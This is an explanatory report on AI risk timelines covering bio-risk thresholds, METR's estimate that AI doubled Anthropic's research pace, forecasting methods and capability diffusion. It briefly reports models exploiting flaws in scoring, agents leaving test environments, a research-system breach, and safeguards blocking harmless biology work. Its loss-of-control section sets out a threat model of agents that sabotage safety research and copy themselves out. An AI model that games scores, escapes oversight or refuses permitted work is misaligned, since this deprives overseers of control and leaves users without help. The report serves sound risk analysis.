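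The higher threshold, CB-2, has been harder to judge. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in 2026, it decided that the model did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

In Anthropic's tests, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 4 would mean insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any model that score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

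Another Anthropic test was less reassuring, because expertise in the exact field mattered less than one might expect, at least for a plan on paper. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with experts in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three beat one of them on every measure.

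In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the reports produced with Opus 5.5 in September. If the two figures are comparable, the time the model saves nearly doubled in under two months, though the plans remained mostly unworkable. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

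Others have criticised how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed its risk threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision rests mostly on tests with human participants, and asks for third-party assessment. Anthropic has also reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it changed from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing a world-leading specialist, which the company calls a clarification. That is hard to accept entirely, because a model can greatly help a team of experts without replacing the best specialist in the field. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 also seems closer to the old wording.

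The company added protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and proposes official warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model removes.

These protections also get in the way of harmless work. Anthropic now releases each of these models in two versions, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the safeguards on Fable 5 blocked so much harmless work that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August. The model still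 refuses work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Date A for novices and for trained people

For trained people working with known pathogens, date A has probably passed. They already have the hands-on skills that beginners in the trial lacked, and they can catch many of a model's mistakes. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 also supports this, and newer models are at least as capable. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported. Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report*. These cases don't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, because the same research can have peaceful uses.

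Date A has probably not arrived for trained teams trying to develop a new weapon. The plans in Anthropic's exercises are still not very feasible, and the models have poor scientific judgement. No published test measures how much improvement is needed, but given how much changed during 2026, it seems safer to plan for one or two years than for five.

For novices, date A may already have passed if the model only has to improve their chances noticeably, and since mid-2025 the two companies have acted as if it has. Date A is probably still ahead if a typical novice has to be able to carry out a mass-casualty attack with the model's help. About 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks in a simplified version of the production stage, with the laboratory and materials provided.

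An attack could succeed even if the typical novice would fail. If many people try, a small improvement in each person's chances can matter, and the most able novices will succeed well before the average one does. Better models and clearer instructions could close much of the gap in production, though access to materials would remain a barrier. Governments should therefore not count on having more than about a year before a model could guide an unusually capable and persistent novice through the parts that depend on knowledge. A new trial with current models could change that estimate in either direction.

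## How AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the window

AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this speeds up progress, models will sooner gain the hacking and biology skills they still lack, while lawmaking, manufacturing and laboratory work will mostly continue at their current pace. AI can help draft a bill or design a vaccine, but parliaments still have to debate the bill, and clinical trials still have to follow patients for months.

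A capability that is 24 months away at the current rate of progress would arrive in 12 months if that rate doubled and in 8 if it tripled. It could arrive sooner if each improved AI sped up the research that produces the next one. Suppose the 24 months of work are split into three equal parts, done at two, four and eight times the current speed. The parts would take 4, 2 and 1 months, so the capability would arrive in 7 months.

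*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for the resulting danger that safety and governance measures fall behind the AI capabilities they are meant to address. It estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

How much the window shrinks depends on who speeds up. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in months. It assumes that people foresee the capability at month 0, defences take 24 months to decide on and build, and attackers strike as soon as they have the capability. Without any speed-up, other developers match the leader after 6 months and release the result without safeguards.

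| Case | Leader has the capability (A) | Attackers have it (D) | Slack against misuse | Slack against loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace everywhere | 24 | 30 | +6 | 0 |
| Only the leader triples its pace | 8 | 30 | +6 | −16 |
| Everyone triples their pace | 8 | 10 | −14 | −16 |

Even if only the leading company speeds up, attackers who depend on slower developers would in practice have a shorter wait, because slower developers learn from the leader and attackers may steal or jailbreak its model. Without these routes, their wait would not change. As the last column shows, a speed-up inside a single company is enough to use up the time for dealing with loss of control.

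### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which reports the results of eleven weeks of research at Anthropic.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the estimate. The team worked only from about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased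 models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, meaning those that software or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

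*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped start the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

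### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to the people doing the research. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. If both had been growing equally fast, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, because two units of growth must become four and computing power still supplies only one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

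Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' output. Making discoveries two to three times faster would therefore take four to nine times the output. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

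The two figures are surprisingly close, but this only weakly supports METR's finding. Cotra's calculation assumes that progress has doubled, and people often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

The amount of code Anthropic produces is also evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth, so the code figures can't establish METR's result by themselves.

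### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a fair concern, since publishing such details could shorten the window. But outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion, including most of the case that AI caused the speed-up.

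A company's own summary may not be enough. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Anthropic's policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the company's models as of an earlier date, 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic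 that they posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

### A one-off gain or a lasting loop?

The most serious challenge to METR's reading comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment on the report in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models by rewarding correct answers on a large scale. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that jump. On this view, Anthropic got the same benefit about a year later, and METR mistook it for the effect of AI doing research.

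Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's lower estimate for all developers together also fits with Anthropic partly catching up. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and it judged that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, whatever started it.

Progress at Anthropic has sped up on either account, so capabilities are arriving sooner than the old trend implied. The dispute matters more for future progress, because a one-off gain would leave progress at its new speed, while a feedback loop could keep raising it. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which it is. Cotra's warning that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on there being a feedback loop.

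### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides a different kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The paper proposes that developers use this measure in shared safety standards.

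*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

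Loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that models are becoming capable seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously in that time, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. Nobody has shown what level of loss corresponds to which dangerous skill.

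The new trend could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the way its models split text into pieces has changed over the years, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused it, since more computing power or human ideas could have had the same effect. The fall is still useful evidence that progress at a second company has sped up, in a part of training that had changed little for years. Researchers need measures like this because the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

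### Loss of control begins inside the developer

Faster AI research matters most for loss of human control, which belongs among the destructive capabilities even though it involves no attacker. The danger can begin inside the company that built the system, so the delay before a capability spreads to others gives no protection. Toner's adaptation buffer applies only to misuse.

Clymer and colleagues describe how this could start during ordinary research, as a company under competitive pressure hands more of its work to AI agents and people follow less of what the agents do. Agents with harmful goals could then sabotage safety research or use the company's computers for unapproved work. If they also copied themselves to outside machines, the capability would appear and spread almost at once. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments in several incidents. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links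 to OpenAI's account of a July breach of its own research systems during an evaluation.

Delaying a model's release helps against misuse but does little to slow AI research, because staff may already be using the model to build its successor. Governments may not know that the model exists. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British and American testing institutes examined models only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use. METR's work at Anthropic partly fills that gap, but METR is not a government body, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

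The paper proposes having safeguards ready by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research. It defines that point as when losing the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold boost is even roughly right, Anthropic has passed that point, and the time between a clear warning and date A, which is the only time available to prepare, is probably shrinking. Passing that point does not mean that Anthropic's models can escape control, and METR's finding of low risk from the July models is some reassurance.

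### What could slow the acceleration

Computing power is the most obvious limit. AI agents can propose thousands of experiments, but each one needs chips, and a two-month training run still takes two months however fast the researchers think. Cotra's calculation includes some of this, which is why making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the rate of progress. On the same assumptions, tripling the rate would require researchers to work about 25 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

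Some results are also hard to check. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check its answers, and METR warned that the acceleration at Anthropic might not extend to "messy" tasks. Epoch AI found faster progress since the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but no speed-up on a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools. METR also reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. If people have to review most of the work, the time this takes will limit how fast research can go.

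These limits may take effect later than one would hope. METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Economists' models are inconclusive. In some of the models described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, automated research compresses many years of progress into months, but this result depends on how well AI labour can make up for scarce computing power.

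The limits probably also affect some dangers more than others. Testing an attack on a simulated network can take only hours, whereas a biological experiment can take weeks and needs someone in a laboratory. Faster AI research should therefore speed up AI's progress on the hacking skills it still lacks more than its progress on the practical work of making a biological weapon.

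## How the dates are forecast, and how past forecasts fared

Several forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI progress, while several for 2026 underestimated it by a wide margin. Most forecasters extend a measured trend, ask experts, or write out a scenario and judge how soon it could happen. All these methods require someone to decide what level of ability would be dangerous, and that choice alone can move the date by more than a year.

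### Extending a trend

Many forecasts extend METR's measurements of time horizons, which it publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and bases on over a hundred software tasks. A 50% horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a chosen target is

months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

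The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Going from 10 hours to 80, for example, takes three.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. If this trend continues, a model would complete half of all year-long software tasks by about July 2028.

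The table shows how the answer changes with the doubling time and the target. All figures are in months from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month (160 hours) | Six months (1,000 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8, if the pace doubled again | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3.6, the latest figure | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 4.2, an estimate for 2023 onwards | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| 6.5, the long-run trend | 13 | 30 | 37 |

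The 4.2-month figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives it as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. METR (2026) calculated the long-run figure in January. Using the long-run trend instead of the latest one moves the forecast for year-long tasks from mid-2028 to the end of 2029.

Errors in the current horizon matter less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the forecast date by only about four months.

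Requiring more reliable success makes a bigger difference. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If newer models have a similar gap, requiring 80% success adds almost two and a half doublings, or about nine months. The trend may also overstate how well models do on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the models had exploited flaws in the scoring.

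Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to a mass-casualty attack, which is a bigger problem than any error in the arithmetic. METR's trend mostly describes software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Its November update also included tasks that need judgement, on which the models did much worse. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An attacker who cannot rehearse a plan probably needs this kind of judgement. Extrapolation therefore seems better suited to hacking than to biological weapons, because in hacking a model can try something and see at once whether it worked.

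Even for hacking, the formula would have given a date that was much too late. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes on hacking tasks. The attack in The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, which is 75 times as long. The horizon would have had to double 6.2 times to reach that length, taking 29 months at AISI's faster estimate of the doubling time and 50 months at its slower one. The earliest forecast would therefore have been February 2028, but Mythos Preview completed the attack in spring 2026.

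Computing power explains part of this gap. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens per attempt on The Last Ones as in its time-horizon tests. Attackers with money can also buy more computing power, so a time horizon measured under a low token limit can make a danger look further away than it is.

Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little more than two hours.

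Cotra's forecast for 2026 was instead too low. In January the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a range from 15 (20th percentile) to 40 (80th percentile). A model released soon afterwards scored about 12 hours, and by March Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The latest figure, about a working week, is at the top of Cotra's range with a month of the year left. The comparison is only rough because METR has changed its tasks since January.

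### Asking experts

Experts can consider things a trend line leaves out, such as whether an attacker could get the materials. But they can be badly wrong about dates, as a 2025 study of epidemics showed.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well. It asked for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With AI that capable, the estimate fell to 0.4% if the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers put safeguards on their proprietary models.

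Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Tests by SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than those experts expected.

The yearly risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% that spring. The experts may have pictured an AI system that could help an attacker as much as a team of virologists could, and the later laboratory trial of novices found a wide gap between test scores and practical help. The experts' estimate that two measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk may prove more reliable than their dates, because it does not depend on when the capability arrives.

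*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, larger and broader survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 and covering 24 kinds of risk. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk by late 2030. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate in the five most severe categories was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). If the chance were the same every year, that would be nearly 5% a year. With practical safeguards, they estimated that only five risks would stay above 10%, including dangerous capabilities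 and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

These figures look far more alarming than those in the epidemic study, partly because the two studies asked about different things. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Their category of dangerous capabilities includes deception, persuasion and cyberattacks as well as weapons. It overlaps with other categories, so the percentages cannot be added together.

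Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody can score the forecasts until late 2030. The experts answered before Anthropic announced Mythos and before METR reported that AI was speeding up AI research, so some would presumably give different answers now.

### Scenarios and their revisions

A scenario describes how one development leads to the next, which makes it easier to see where the forecast could fail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) follows by about the end of that year.

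For a while, AI progress seemed slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. In the forum thread that tdo started, commenters noted in August 2025 that it had projected a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of that month, while the best model had about 75%. They also thought the steepest version of its time-horizon curve was badly off. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2030, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026).

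The forecasters reversed course that November and moved their dates earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself has sped up AI progress about 1.7 times, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

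Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters' own detailed model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

That February date deserves little weight. In August, the most aggressive version of the same model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and filtering out the futures that turned out wrong does not fix an unidentified flaw in the model. Such a large surprise could also mean that METR's estimate, which had a wide range, is too high. Several of the other methods also rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

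Nikola Jurkovic, who contributed to METR's November update, similarly moved to a later forecast and then returned to an earlier one. In December 2024, Jurkovic's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of work, was 2027. An edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in February 2026 moved the median to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish". By 17 November, it was back to about the end of 2027.

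Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence in early 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Jurkovic starts from METR's work at Anthropic. *AI 2027* placed the current AI speedup of research in about March 2027, so the scenario, which many readers found extreme, has turned out too slow on this measure. Jurkovic concludes that in many futures where the leading company has not learned to control such systems, people would have to slow or pause development within 6 to 12 months to avoid a catastrophe.

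Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimates in an interview the same month, speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk that AI takes control from people in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

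Christiano's main reason is that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI. Christiano also doubts that developers could safely hold back a very powerful system, because their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing it.

Christiano's and Jurkovic's forecasts are close, though Christiano sounds more cautious. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If the chance stayed the same every month, it would reach 50% overall by about the summer of 2028, only a few months after Jurkovic's median.

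Others expect it to take longer. Tadepalli had endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were reading too much into them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR studied only whether AI is automating AI research. An AI system that excels at this might still need data from other fields to beat experts there, and collecting the data could take a long time. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training that METR had ruled out as a major cause. If Tadepalli is right, AI improving itself explains less of the speed-up.

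The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI research will speed up so much that it produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel himself forecasts superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

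Mowshowitz also points out that people who argue about "timelines" often mean different events, from the first system with a certain skill to the moment when human decisions no longer matter. This confuses estimates of the window more than the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo does. A model does not need to be superintelligent to help someone attack a power grid or make a known pathogen. AI that beat top experts at nearly everything would know how to do both, so models would have that knowledge by the arrival of superintelligence at about the latest. A government that accepted Erdil's median of 2040 might therefore have less than 14 years to prepare for misuse. The date of superintelligence matters much more directly for loss of control.

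The revisions are also a reason not to plan around any one forecast. Jurkovic's median moved two years later and then two years earlier within 24 months. A new law or vaccine factory can take that long, so a government that changed its plans with each revision might never finish one.

### Earlier claims about the time left

AI companies have been telling governments for years that time is short, and some of these claims can now be checked. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. He was concerned that AI would supply the knowledge needed for such attacks, which most people had lacked.

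The claim was about what AI would make possible, so the lack of a publicly known AI-enabled attack on that scale doesn't refute it. The evidence on capability is mixed. Current models can probably help trained people considerably, but very few beginners with AI finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

The date in Amodei's warning was therefore too early, at least for novices. It was roughly right for trained people, though they needed the help least. The warning was also hard to test, because "could enable" doesn't specify how much help would make it correct. The experts in the epidemic study made a more precise forecast, that the virology milestone would come after 2030, but they were off by far more.

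In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that the time for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". It pointed to rapid progress in skills that could be misused. The best AI score on a set of real coding problems, for example, had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. Anthropic also recalled warning about a year earlier that, within two to three years, frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and in biological, chemical and similar weapons.

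On hacking, Anthropic was right about both the direction and the timing. The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By March the company had found hacking ability in its model Mythos that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) compares to a nation state's. In April it announced Project Glasswing, its effort to get software repaired before attackers had similar models. Anthropic had some control over whether its warning came true, since it built Mythos.

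Governments did only a little of what Anthropic wanted. California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Moses (2026) judges in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a year later it was still the state's only significant law on frontier model safety. One newer law sets up voluntary audits, and another creates a register of auditors that will not start until 2029.

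Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline cannot be tested, because the company never described what would happen if the time for prevention ran out. In May 2026 governments could still pass laws, and Anthropic was still asking for them. Someone who thought the deadline was real could cite the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but a sceptic could reply that none of them has been catastrophic.

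Claims about the time left would be easier to check if they gave a date for D, the point when people who would misuse a capability can get it without safeguards. For example, Anthropic could have predicted that by April 2026 anyone would be able to download a model with a stated level of hacking skill. Testers could then have checked the prediction by measuring the hacking skill of the open-weight models available that month.

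## How dangerous capabilities spread from leading models to everyone

Open-weight models now take roughly four to seven months to match the hacking skills of the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. That delay is the diffusion lag, D − A, for attackers who wait for a model they can download. Attackers who can jailbreak or steal a closed model wait less.

### Why a capability gets cheaper after it first appears

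Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h turns dollars into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year.

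Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms meant that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months, so training that cost $1,000 would cost about $6 four years later. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell by a similar amount, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

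Language models have followed a similar path. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, took about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 126 for GPT-4. That 20-point gap is about two and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Developers who follow the leader can save even more by training on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing power that GPT-5 did. At the older rate of improvement, the computing power needed for a given score would have fallen by less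 than half in that time. Distillation and faster progress in algorithms could each explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also leaves out the computing power behind any stronger model whose outputs Moonshot may have used.

In the model by Pilz and colleagues, falling costs allow more developers to afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and give every developer more performance for the same money (the performance effect). If a dangerous capability appears once an AI system reaches a certain level of performance, the company with the largest budget gets there first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by small groups and individuals. By then, the first company's systems are far more capable.

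The leaders also have advantages that the basic model leaves out. Investment by AI companies grew about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, and frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the leaders to keep discovering new capabilities first. The leaders could use that head start for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a better model may not help much where attacking is easier than defending. For example, a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker model.

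### Routes that avoid the cost of training

Small groups and individuals who cannot yet afford to train a dangerous model can use one that somebody else has trained.

Dangerous capabilities can spread quickly partly because closed developers compete with each other. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, but that same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anyone able to get past OpenAI's safeguards therefore had access to similar capabilities less than a month later.

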